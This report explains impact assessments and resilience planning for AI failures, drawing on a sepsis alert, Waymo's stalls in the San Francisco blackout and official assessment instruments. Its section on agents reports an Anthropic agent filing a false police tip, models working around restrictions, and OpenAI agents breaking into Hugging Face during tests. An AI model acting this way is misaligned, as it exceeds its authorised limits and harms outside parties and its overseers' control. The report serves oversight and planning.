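# Impact assessments for AI system failures: finding where resilience matters most

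## What is an impact assessment for AI failures, and what is resilience?

An impact assessment for AI failures is a study of what would happen to people and services if an AI system stopped, gave wrong answers or took wrong actions. An organisation normally does one before putting the system into use, and repeats it when the system or its surroundings change. The findings help the organisation decide where it most needs resilience, which is the ability to resist a failure, absorb it, recover from it and adapt afterwards. The practice is new for AI, and most of its methods come from older fields, chiefly the assessment of public projects and the safety engineering of aircraft and reactors.

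Suppose a hospital is about to switch on an automated alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, a US company that sells hospital record software, makes one of the most widely deployed tools of this kind. The software gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score exceeds a threshold the hospital chooses. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, and reports that 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025, by Epic's count. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, the other 40% set off no alert in time, and only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. Epic told Scientific American that studies in clinical settings have found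 its sepsis model improved outcomes.

A hospital would want all of this information before switching the tool on, but it still wouldn't know what its ward staff will do when the scores stop arriving.

### Failure, hazard, impact and risk

An AI failure occurs when an AI system stops, gives wrong output or takes a wrong action, whether or not anyone notices at the time. This definition is deliberately broad, so a false sepsis alert counts as a failure even if the software ran exactly as its developer, Epic, built it.

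A hazard is broader still. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science guided by more than 100 experts, defines it as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. An AI failure and a power cut are both hazards for the hospital's patients. Impact is the harm or loss of service that follows, described by how severe it is, how many people it reaches, how long it lasts and whether anyone can undo it. The same missed alert has no impact if a nurse has already spotted the patient, but a grave one if nobody has. Risk combines impact with likelihood, or, in the report's definition, the severity of a harm with its probability.

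Multiplying the two and protecting first against whatever scores highest can mislead, as the sepsis case shows. Wong and colleagues' figures allow a rough count for MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland, which had 103,818 eligible visits over about 55 weeks, 1,850 of them involving sepsis. At the 60% threshold, the tool would have caught about 1,110 of those cases, missed about 740 and flagged some 4,400 patients who did not have sepsis. That is eleven or twelve false alarms and about two misses a day.

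A false alarm takes a nurse or doctor a few minutes at the bedside. Enough of them will wear down anyone's attention, but each one is minor, and the hospital can plan for the total. Suppose the scores stop for two days once in five years. About ten septic patients would pass through MetroHealth in that time, and the alert would have flagged six of them. The outage looks trivial next to the roughly 700 septic patients the alert misses each year.

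Whether the rare failure is trivial depends on whether the hospital has another way to catch sepsis. If nurses still screen patients by hand, the hospital loses six early warnings but keeps looking for sepsis. If it dropped hand screening when it bought the software, then for two days nobody on any ward has the job of looking for sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, a 2026 evaluation of the same tool, reports that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. The harm is irreversible and can affect every ward at once, and staff have had no practice in handling it. Clinicians at least learn from the daily misses that they cannot leave sepsis to the software. The rare failure can therefore need more protection than the frequent one, although a hospital that kept hand screening might do better to spend its money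 on reducing the misses.

### Why accuracy is not enough

The protection that the outage calls for is not a more accurate model. It is resilience, by which Bengio and colleagues mean how well the systems of a society can resist a shock or harm, absorb it, recover from it and adapt to it. (Their glossary leaves out "resist", which would put prevention outside the term; the fuller wording is the one they build on.) They have whole societies in mind, but the four verbs fit a single hospital well enough:

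- Resisting means making a failure less likely or less severe before it happens. The hospital could test the alert on its own patients before relying on it, as Wong and colleagues advise.
- Absorbing means keeping the critical function going during the failure. Nurses screen by hand while the scores are missing.
- Recovering means restoring normal service. Here that includes going back over patients who arrived during the gap, as well as restarting the software.
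- Adapting means changing the service so that the next failure does less damage, for instance by adding an alarm that sounds when scores stop.

Resilience complements technical safeguards, the protections that developers build into the AI itself. Bengio and colleagues argue that safeguards may fail once a system is in use, and that some risks appear only in new settings, in the interaction between AI and other social systems, or in chains of effects that no developer controls. For example, a developer cannot test whether a ward has stopped screening by hand. The same report found that no combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely, according to a summary on the law blog Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Resilience is therefore one layer in what engineers call defence in depth, the use of several independent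 protections so that the others still work if one fails.

The argument for building resilience is stronger than the evidence for any particular way of doing it. Research on disasters, climate and health suggests that resilience measures reduce vulnerability to technological failures and improve recovery. For AI, Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence that the measures work, and describe society's efforts so far as uneven and largely untested.

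### Two traditions

People who assess AI failures draw on two bodies of practice that grew up apart.

One kind of impact assessment is used to identify who is harmed. The best-known example is the environmental impact assessment, in which planners study how a road or dam would affect the land and the people around it before anyone builds it. Privacy and human rights assessments apply similar questions to other kinds of decision, and assessments of automated decisions apply them to software. In May 2025 the international standards body ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42005, a guide to assessing the impact of AI systems. The final draft (ISO, 2025), dated that January, defines such an assessment as a formal, documented process in which an organisation considers the impacts of its AI on individuals, groups and societies. The definition doesn't mention failure, but the published standard spends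 just under a page on system failures and foreseeable misuse, compared with about three pages on benefits and harms.

The other tradition examines what breaks and how service resumes. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a research agenda for AI safety, traces this way of thinking to aircraft flight control and nuclear reactors, where engineers check whether a critical system keeps working as intended through human error, sabotage by insiders or the loss of a component. Continuity planning in hospitals is a more everyday version. *When Healthcare Systems Go Dark*, from the patient-safety organisation ECRI, urges hospitals to test that they can restore their backups quickly, assign outage roles to named people, and write downtime plans around how their own staff work. It warns against generic documents that sit unused until a crisis.

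An assessor from either tradition would miss something on the sepsis ward. A continuity planner looks for interruptions, and so could miss a model that delivers wrong scores on schedule. An assessor from the first tradition is better placed to find that harm, and would ask whether it falls more heavily on some patients than others. Wong and colleagues examined this by comparing the tool's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that it closely followed how common sepsis was in each group. But an assessor could complete that inquiry without finding out who screens patients during an outage. ISO's draft does include both traditions in its list of related assessments, where the business impact assessment, a continuity planner's tool, appears beside the environmental and privacy kinds.

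### A good model and a dependent service

Most testing of AI measures the quality of a model. Wong and colleagues report a standard measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would score 0.5. Epic's second version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 across the four health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first, and was higher at every site.

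A model's accuracy does not measure what a hospital would lose if the model stopped working, and two hospitals running the same software could face very different losses. Singapore AISI therefore distinguishes evaluating an AI system from assessing the wider system around it, including an organisation's people, processes and incentives. It gives the example of a company that discovers worrying behaviour in its AI, where the resulting risk depends largely on whether the company has a process for escalating the problem or plays it down to get on with other work. It adds that these wider audits are still uncommon in AI.

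Heart monitoring shows how heavily a service can depend on AI. In *Advanced Technology and Innovative Staffing Push the Envelope in Cardiac Monitoring*, a doctor at the Cleveland Clinic explained that about a dozen technicians at a time watch the heart rhythms of 1,100 to 1,200 patients there. They can do this because an algorithm draws their attention to the patients who need it. Without the algorithm, each technician would have nearly a hundred patients to follow. The technicians are a real fallback, meaning a way to continue the service without its AI component, but they could hardly monitor that many patients alone for long.

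Some hospitals are now removing that fallback. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Community Outraged When Hospital Moves to Automate Healthcare Jobs With AI* that Mercy Health-Springfield Regional Medical Center in Ohio is about to replace dozens of such technicians. Wilkins calls the replacement AI, while the hospital describes it only as upgraded "patient monitoring technology" that brings information closer to the bedside. Either way, a test of the new equipment's accuracy would miss the main change, which is that the people who used to notice a problem and call a nurse will be gone. Wilkins says this exposes the hospital to dangers including internet outages and cyberattacks.

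A better model can therefore leave a service more exposed. If a hospital trusts the second version of the sepsis alert enough to stop screening by hand, failures become less frequent but an outage has a greater impact. Which effect is larger depends on the hospital and can't be determined from accuracy figures alone.

A service can also stay disrupted after the failed component is restored. Bengio and colleagues write that New York's airports resumed operations fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but that flights were still delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from reaching work.

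### From describing the use to testing the fallback

Put together, the two traditions yield a chain of six steps. For the sepsis alert it would run roughly like this.

1. Describe the use. The hospital writes down who sees the scores, which decisions rest on them, and what staff will stop doing once the alert is live.
2. Trace the failure. Assessors follow each kind of failure from the software to the patient: the scores stop, no alert sounds, nobody orders a blood test, and the antibiotics come late. They do the same for scores that keep arriving while growing less accurate, a decline that clinicians may not see, as a hospital quality leader warned in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI brings new risk to clinical decision support tools, quality leader warns*.
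3. Rate the impact. They judge severity, reach, duration and reversibility, and then how likely the failure is.
4. Compare uses. The same hospital may also use AI to take dictation and to schedule operating rooms. It ranks these by how much patients would suffer without them, and decides in advance how much disruption to each it can accept.
5. Choose measures. For clinics that use AI in fertility treatment, *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* (2026) recommends written manual procedures for outages. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* (2026) proposes fixing beforehand what will make a service suspend its AI, such as a serious error that staff can trace to the system. Its authors add that the evidence they examined does not show whether such measures reduce harm.
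6. Test them. Staff switch the alert off on an ordinary day and see whether hand screening really happens.

Impact assessments need to be repeated. ISO advises organisations to consider reassessing when the intended use, the data, the system's performance, the law or the operating environment changes, and to finish the new assessment before making the change that prompted it. This depends on monitoring, which can't be taken for granted. In interviews for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), most institutions described ad hoc methods of monitoring the AI they had deployed. One medical informatics chief recalled that about five years earlier his field had monitored nothing, and that his hospital began by checking once a year.

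Hospitals have had more practice with failures of ordinary software, and their experience suggests why the last step matters. *Adoption Strategies and Workarounds in the Evolution of Information Infrastructures* (2026) describes how health services in Scotland coped when a shared record of patients' key information went down. Contingency plans directed clinicians to support teams, who passed on the information by telephone or secure email. In 2022, a security failure took down Adastra, a system that out-of-hours services relied on, and health boards gave those services access to the hospitals' record system instead. The substitute worked, but the out-of-hours staff had to learn to use it during the outage.

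## How do AI systems fail once people depend on them?

An outage like Adastra's is hard to miss because staff try to use the system and can't. Other AI failures give no such signal, so an assessor who plans only for outages will overlook them. The table sorts failures by what an assessor must look for.

| Failure | How it might look in a hospital | What the assessor needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
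| Outage | Sepsis scores stop arriving | How soon staff notice, and what they do next |
| Silent degradation | Scores arrive on time but fit the hospital's patients less and less well | Who compares the scores with what happened to the patients |
| Varying answers | An AI tool summarises the same record twice and mentions an allergy only once | Whether anyone has run the same case many times |
| Changed model | The supplier updates the model, and the old alert threshold now catches fewer patients | Whether the supplier must give notice, and what the hospital retests |
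| Agent exceeding its instructions | A scheduling agent cancels operations nobody asked it to cancel | What the agent is able to do, as well as what staff have told it to do |
| Loss of something the AI needs | The laboratory feed stops, and the software scores patients on old results | What the system depends on, and how it behaves without it |

The categories overlap. A supplier's update can cause silent degradation, for example, and a power cut can cause an outage.

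### Outages

*Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) lists outages at six large organisations between 12 and 17 November 2026, with the explanations given so far. Microsoft's lasted nearly 24 hours and affected users in 74 countries and territories. The company traced it to a bug that it had introduced on its networking servers in July and that spread worldwide when the safeguards for containing regional problems failed. More than 10,000 companies lost access to Workday, a business software service, because of an unintended connection between its disaster-recovery systems and its live databases. Overloaded routers at the US Federal Aviation Administration led to a nationwide ground stop and 12,462 cancelled flights. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug in its hardware systems, and Apple blamed an internal update. United Airlines' pilots could not obtain final aircraft weights, and Kerravala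 gives no underlying cause.

None of the stated causes involves AI. AI-written code may have played a part somewhere, but that is conjecture, so an assessor should not count these outages as evidence about AI. The exception is a small part of the Microsoft outage, when a fault in a network server cut people off from Copilot, the company's AI assistant, as well as email. Testing Copilot's answers would not have predicted that. Workday's outage shows a different risk, because the company's own disaster-recovery systems helped cause it.

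### Silent degradation

Silent degradation means a system keeps responding normally while its answers become less correct. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, considers it the most important difference between AI failures and those continuity planners are used to. Degradation can begin after a change in the people or events a model deals with, or after a supplier alters the model.

Shelby's example is a lender that uses a model to score credit applications and gradually starts lending to a new group of customers. The model still scores every application within its time limit, and every measure of availability stays normal. But its scores are increasingly miscalibrated, meaning that the predicted chances of default no longer match actual default rates.

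As a hypothetical example, suppose the model gives the average approved applicant a 4% chance of default. That was accurate for the old customers, but the true figure for the new ones is 8%. On 10,000 loans to new customers, the lender expects 400 defaults and gets 800. If the lender has set its impact tolerance (the largest disruption it has decided in advance to accept) at two hours of downtime, it records no breach, because the service never went down.

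Shelby concludes that the lender has to monitor the mix of incoming applications and the calibration of the model's scores, as well as uptime. Monitoring applications gives the earlier warning, since a change in applicants shows up within weeks while defaults may take months. But it can't show that decisions have become worse, so the lender also needs to check calibration. Calibration checks can still miss errors, because if the model scores some of the new customers too harshly, the lender turns them down and never learns that they would have repaid.

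The lender must also decide beforehand how much miscalibration counts as a failure. For example, it might hand applications to human underwriters once defaults reach 1.5 times the predicted rate. Without a threshold, staff watching a slow decline have no clear point at which to act.

By the time they do act, the records may already contain errors. Risk and Resilience Hub's *What Your BIA Misses When AI Is in the Critical Path* (2026), an article for continuity planners, points out that manual procedures usually assume the system's earlier outputs were right. Underwriters who take over from the faulty model would inherit the loans and credit limits it had already approved. The article therefore advises organisations to record the last state in which they had reason to trust the AI, so they know how far back to check. It also proposes a question that any assessor could ask a service's managers: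 if the AI's outputs were incorrect for 24 hours, how would you know?

It is unclear how common partial, unannounced failures are. Shelby writes that AI makes them the normal case, and Risk and Resilience Hub calls them more likely than downtime, but both argue from how the technology works and neither counts actual failures. Their case for looking for these failures is still strong, because a service that monitors only uptime cannot tell how often they happen.

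### Varying answers and changed models

Many AI systems can give different answers to the same input. A language model usually picks each word at random from a set of likely ones, so a second run may produce different text. This is often harmless, as when two summaries of a medical record differ only in wording. It is a failure when the difference changes a decision, for example when two people with identical insurance claims get different results.

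A single successful test proves little when a system can respond differently to the same input. Suppose a system mishandles a particular claim one time in 50. One test has a 98% chance of missing the problem, and ten tests have about an 82% chance. An assessor would need to run that claim roughly 150 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the error. Shelby notes that this variation also hampers investigations, because rerunning the input may not reproduce the mistake. To explain a bad decision later, an organisation needs to have saved the output when the system produced it.

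Changes by the supplier are harder to test for, because they can come after the assessment is finished. A supplier may change the version of a model that customers use over the internet without notice, and Shelby concedes that drift is considerably harder to monitor in such a model than in one the firm hosts itself. Even an improvement can cause trouble. If a hospital tunes its sepsis threshold to one version of a model, and the next version is more accurate but tends to give lower scores, the hospital will catch fewer patients until someone resets the threshold.

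Continuity planners set a recovery time objective, a deadline for getting a system running again after an outage. Risk and Resilience Hub observes that an organisation can meet this deadline and still be running a different AI from the one its process was designed around, because the model version, its instructions or its data have changed. The assessor should ask which test cases staff will rerun before they trust the restored system.

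### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis there to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote operator to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also reports that a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog, and cars stood in the road while they waited for a response.

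The fullest account of the consequences is SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator on behalf of the city's transport and emergency services. Waymo reported that 829 of its cars were operating in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and that they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. In 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) later reported more than 1,500 stalled cars, but that figure seems to be the number of stops.

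In the remaining cases, and during some of the longer waits, the cars got in the way of emergency crews. An ambulance arrived at a call 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo stopped it. Another Waymo blocked a fire engine's route to a working fire. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFMTA doesn't record what happened to the patient waiting for the ambulance, and it acknowledges that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

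Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's explanation largely supports him. The company said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, found them effective in smaller outages, and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet. By March 2026 it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED, or one for every 43. That may be enough when cars need help at different times, but during a power cut hundreds need it at once.

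An assessment before the blackout would have needed to estimate how many requests the robotaxi fleet would send its operators if traffic lights failed across a whole district, and how many the operators could clear in an hour. Such an event was easy to foresee. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the head of George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre said that California loses power all the time.

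An impact assessment would also have had to cover what happens after the company switches the service off. Waymo suspended operations at 5:55 p.m., but the city received the largest number of reports between 6 and 8 p.m. Unlike an offline chatbot, a car that is out of service still takes up a lane until somebody moves it. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that Waymo and city officials agree that first responders have had to do this too often.

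The hotline also needed testing. According to SFCTA's summary of a March hearing, Waymo explained that the surge in requests from cars also delayed answers on the hotline. So the emergency route for clearing a stuck car got slower just as more cars were stuck. Dispatchers had already had trouble with the hotline during an emergency on 8 June 2025, when they called it five times, for 38 minutes altogether, without an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

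Waymo has since updated its cars to handle dark traffic signals more decisively and says it has improved its staffing for large incidents. Starting in July 2026, a state law required companies to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds. On July 4, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show and blocked it for hours, KQED reported.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

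An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as filling in a form or changing a file, and it can fail by doing something its operator never intended. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The message claimed that the sender recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched a description. According to 102.5 The Bone's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

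Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. The tip had gone to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) judges that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. That is a fair description of what happened, but officials did not explain why the tip went to spam, so an assessor can't tell whether the police were well protected or lucky. If the tip had got through, detectives could have spent time on a witness who did not exist, and a grieving family might have had false hope.

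Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour it reported to "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction instead of stopping, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The Philadelphia case seems to fit that description poorly, since no instruction prohibited the agent from submitting the form. It looks more like a gap in a list of prohibitions, and an assessor cannot expect to close every such gap by adding to the list. It would have been more useful to ask beforehand what the agent could reach. An agent visiting random live websites will eventually find a form whose submissions real people act on. The assessor could then have asked whether the exercise needed live websites, who would review the agent's submissions, and how soon.

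During an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Risk and Resilience Hub argues that nothing malfunctioned, because the models pursued their assigned goal by a route nobody had authorised. The distinction matters little for an impact assessment, because the agents still took a wrong action against an outside company, and a plan triggered only by malfunctions would have missed it. Shelby adds that an autonomous system's errors can spread faster than a person can intervene, so the limits on what it can reach have to be in place before it starts.

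### What incident records show and hide

Incident databases collect cases like these. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from the public, and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Both rely heavily on news coverage. They are useful for learning what can go wrong. An assessor planning a delivery-robot service could read about the San Francisco blackout and add a power cut, a jammed hotline and a blocked ambulance to the scenarios to test.

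Incident databases are much less useful for judging how often something goes wrong. Calculating a rate requires a denominator, such as the number of trips or decisions, which the databases rarely record. They also contain only failures that somebody noticed, reported and made public, and the chance of this varies greatly by type of failure. Suppose 100 outages and 100 cases of silent degradation occur, but only 90 of the outages and five of the degradation cases become known. Outages would look 18 times as common in the database.

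In San Francisco, public reports can be compared with a company's own count, which is rarely possible. SFMTA identified 42 separate reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, while Waymo disclosed 1,593 stoppages for a slightly different period, or about 38 stoppages for every report. The comparison is rough, since a quarter of the reports mentioned several cars and many stoppages were probably too short to bother anyone. But SFMTA is sure that its records are well short of the true number, because staff put helping the public ahead of paperwork. Transport controllers described more blocked buses and trams than anyone wrote down. Records are therefore likely to be least complete in the emergencies where impact is greatest. Waymo also knew of only two occasions on which first responders had to move a car by hand, while the city had documented at least four.

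Companies also withhold information about failures. Nearly three weeks after the blackout, Waymo had still not said how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo later volunteered the totals but claimed confidentiality for the detailed reports it gives the state regulator. The city therefore can't see how long each stoppage lasted or whether it was near a fire station, and an assessor needs those details to distinguish a three-minute pause on an empty street from a blocked ambulance.

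Even the company that develops an AI system may not know when it has failed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 records of its models' activity for break-ins to outside systems during security tests. The search found three but overlooked some records, and when staff came across these in August they found a fourth break-in, dating from January. Anthropic then widened the search to some 481 million records and found no others as serious. Few organisations that use AI keep logs on that scale or have the means to search them. Police in Philadelphia had filed a false tip as spam and learned what it was only because Anthropic told them.

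## What do official impact assessments ask about failure?

Incident records leave out so many failures that an organisation has to think through what could fail before it happens. Many will use an official form or standard to do this, and busy staff tend to answer the questions on the form and little else.

Four official instruments show how much the questions differ. ISO/IEC 42005 is voluntary guidance for any organisation. Canada's federal departments fill in a scored questionnaire, explained in the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative rules for those departments. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some users of high-risk AI to assess its impact on fundamental rights, such as privacy and equal treatment. The US government's rules for its own agencies are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through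 Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management.

| Instrument | Who completes it | When | What it asks about failure | What the answers trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, if it chooses to | At times the organisation sets | The impact of a system failure, and separately of foreseeable misuse | The organisation's own approval process |
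| Canada's questionnaire | Federal departments that automate decisions about clients, fully or partly | At the start of design, and again before the system goes into use | Whether a non-automated alternative exists for a long outage, and how much harm decisions could do | One of four impact levels, each with its own safeguards |
| EU Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | Before first use, from 2 December 2027 | Risks of harm to the people affected, and what the user will do if they occur | A notification to the regulator |
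| US M-25-21 | Federal agencies that use high-impact AI | Before deployment, with periodic updates | No specific question; a separate rule requires a fail-safe "when practicable" | An official's signature accepting the risk |

### ISO/IEC 42005

The standard has two main parts. Clause 5 covers the assessment process: when to assess, what to include, who is responsible, who approves the result and how to monitor the system afterwards. The organisation also sets its own thresholds for sensitive uses and its own scales of impact. Clause 6 covers the resulting document, which describes the system, its data, where people will use it, those it affects, and the impacts the organisation can reasonably foresee.

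The table of contents of Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025), an identical national edition, shows that clause 6.8.3 separates the impact of a system failure from the impact of reasonably foreseeable misuse. In a hospital, it would be a failure if sepsis scores became less accurate over time, and misuse if a manager used accurate scores to decide which wards should lose nurses. Both could hurt patients, but better monitoring would help only with the failure.

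The standard's example template repeats the split and includes an entry headed "Impact of AI system failure". A hospital could write there that nurses will screen by hand from the next round if the scores stop, and that nobody currently checks the scores for drift. It could also write only "staff will use clinical judgement". Either answer would complete the entry, and because the standard is voluntary, no regulator will reject the second.

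The ISO standard includes an annex on aligning the assessment with others an organisation already does. This may be the standard's most useful part for continuity, because a hospital's continuity planners, for example, may already know how long each ward can manage without its software.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's questionnaire is compulsory when a federal department automates an administrative decision, meaning one that affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes systems that only assist the officer who makes the final decision. The department must publish its final answers online.

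One question deals directly with outages. Under the wording in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), a department must answer yes or no to whether a non-automated alternative is "planned and available" in case the system is down for an extended period. The department doesn't have to describe the alternative, estimate how many cases it could handle or report whether anyone has tried it. The question is in a section worth at most 17 of the 169 risk points, so the answer can't change the score much.

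Other questions in the questionnaire concern dependence less directly. One is what would happen if the department did not deploy the system, and a possible answer is that it could not deliver the service at all. But before launch, the old process usually still exists, so the department may truthfully answer that the service would be slower. That answer will be out of date three years later, when the department has reassigned the staff who ran the old process. Two others are whether the project will have major effects on staff numbers or roles, and whether the system will do something no human currently does. A department that answers yes to both should think hard before claiming to have a non-automated alternative.

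The questionnaire covers the decisions themselves in far more detail. Departments rate how reversible the effects of a decision are, how long they could last, and how seriously they could affect people's rights, dignity, health and finances. They also give the proportion of clients the system will cover and rate the harm to anyone it wrongly includes or overlooks. Except for that last rating, these questions mostly measure how much is at stake in a decision, whether it is right or wrong, rather than what happens when the system fails.

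### Scoring an invented system

Suppose a department builds a model that reads applications for a disability benefit and recommends whether to approve them. The scores in this example are invented, but the maximums and the scoring rules are the Secretariat's.

| Area | Invented score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 12 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 6 | 8 |
| Impact | 32 | 52 |
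| Data | 26 | 55 |
| Raw impact score | 94 | 169 |

The raw score is 55.6% of the maximum, which puts the project at Level III, "high impact". Level I covers scores up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV up to 100%.

The department then answers 41 questions about mitigation, which are worth 77 points. If it earns at least 80% of those points, it can deduct 15% from the raw score. The threshold is 61.6 points, so the department needs 62. The deduction then lowers the score to 79.9, or 47.3% of the maximum, and moves the project from Level III to Level II.

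That one point matters because the level determines which safeguards the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires. Under the 2023 text, a Level II system could decide without direct human involvement. At Level III, a human had to make the final decision, and the head of the department had to approve the system. The directive has changed since then, but the Secretariat's guidance of May 2026 confirms that the extent of human involvement still depends on the level. The type of expert review also depends on the level, and the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires a review for every project above Level I.

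The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, but have no category for continuity of service. A department could therefore earn the deduction through careful work on bias, appeals and data protection without knowing how it would handle an outage.

The instructions also require a department that doesn't know the answer to a question to select the option with the lowest score, which seems the wrong way round for assessing failure. If unknown answers lowered the invented project's raw score by ten points, to 84 or 49.7%, the project would land at Level II without any mitigation. A department that had looked into the same questions and found problems would face stricter duties. On the question about a non-automated alternative, the lowest-scoring answer is presumably "yes", so a department that doesn't know whether it has a fallback would report that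 it does.

The questions about data are worth up to 55 points, slightly more than those about impact. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the Treasury Board set the points for each question by judging its significance relative to the others, and using personal data raises the score. The institute warns that quantifying AI risk has its own problems. One is that a model that chooses which food shipments inspectors should open could score low, because it might use no personal data and each of its decisions would be brief and easy to reverse. Yet if it stopped, the inspectors would have to hold up shipments or let them through unchecked.

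### Has Canada kept its continuity rule?

Besides the yes-or-no question, the 2023 directive had a continuity rule, which required nothing at the lowest impact level. At higher levels, a department had to have recovery strategies and business continuity plans ready in case the system became unavailable. Of the rules in the four instruments, this one came closest to requiring resilience on the basis of an impact score.

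The rule may since have been removed. In November 2024, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed deleting both the requirement and its row in the table of safeguards. The government then amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

The numbering of the amended directive suggests that the continuity rule survived. In the 2023 text, three subsections, on training, continuity and security, stood between the rule on analysing effects on different population groups and the rule on consulting lawyers. The proposal dropped the one on continuity. In the Secretariat's 2026 guidance, the rules on population groups and lawyers are numbered 6.3.8 and 6.3.12, which leaves room for three subsections again. The third could be something new, however, so a department should check the amended directive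 to see whether it has this duty.

Even without the rule, departments may still have a duty to plan for outages. The 2023 version referred to a separate directive on security management, and the government lists consistency across its policies as one aim of the 2025 amendments. The drafters may only have wanted to remove a duplicate.

Even if the rule survived, it has a weakness because it is triggered by a system's impact level, which depends mostly on how the system's decisions could affect clients and on the data it uses. The level barely reflects how badly the service would cope without the system. The food inspection model could be rated Level I, where the 2023 rule required no continuity plan.

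In *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), AIGS Canada, a group that works on AI governance and safety, asked the government to require scenario planning and safety cases for advanced AI, with safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It would be much more work than a questionnaire and excessive for most benefit forms, but a department could not complete a serious one without explaining what happens when the system fails.

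### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 applies to deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, rather than to the companies that develop it. As the EU adopted it in 2024, it covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, as well as deployers that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. The assessment must contain six things:

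- the processes in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the kinds of people and groups likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its arrangements for internal governance and complaints.

None of these mentions outages or continuity of service, but a conscientious deployer could cover both. For example, if an ambulance service uses AI to rank emergency calls and the ranking stops, callers could die waiting, which is a specific risk of harm to an identifiable group. The service could use the last item to explain how dispatchers would rank calls themselves. Another ambulance service could write only about biased rankings and complaints, and its assessment would look just as complete.

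The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced a draft questionnaire on 16 November 2026. The Commission's AI Office wrote it with input from the EU's fundamental rights agency. The questionnaire follows the structure of the six items, so it will probably add little about continuity unless somebody asks for it. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and the Commission has also invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. Those trials would be a good way to test whether people who follow the questions write about outages at all.

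Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and report the results to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. They must update the information when any of the six elements changes. Replacing the dispatchers who could rank calls by hand ought to count as such a change, because it alters the process in which the service uses the AI, but a deployer might not consider it one.

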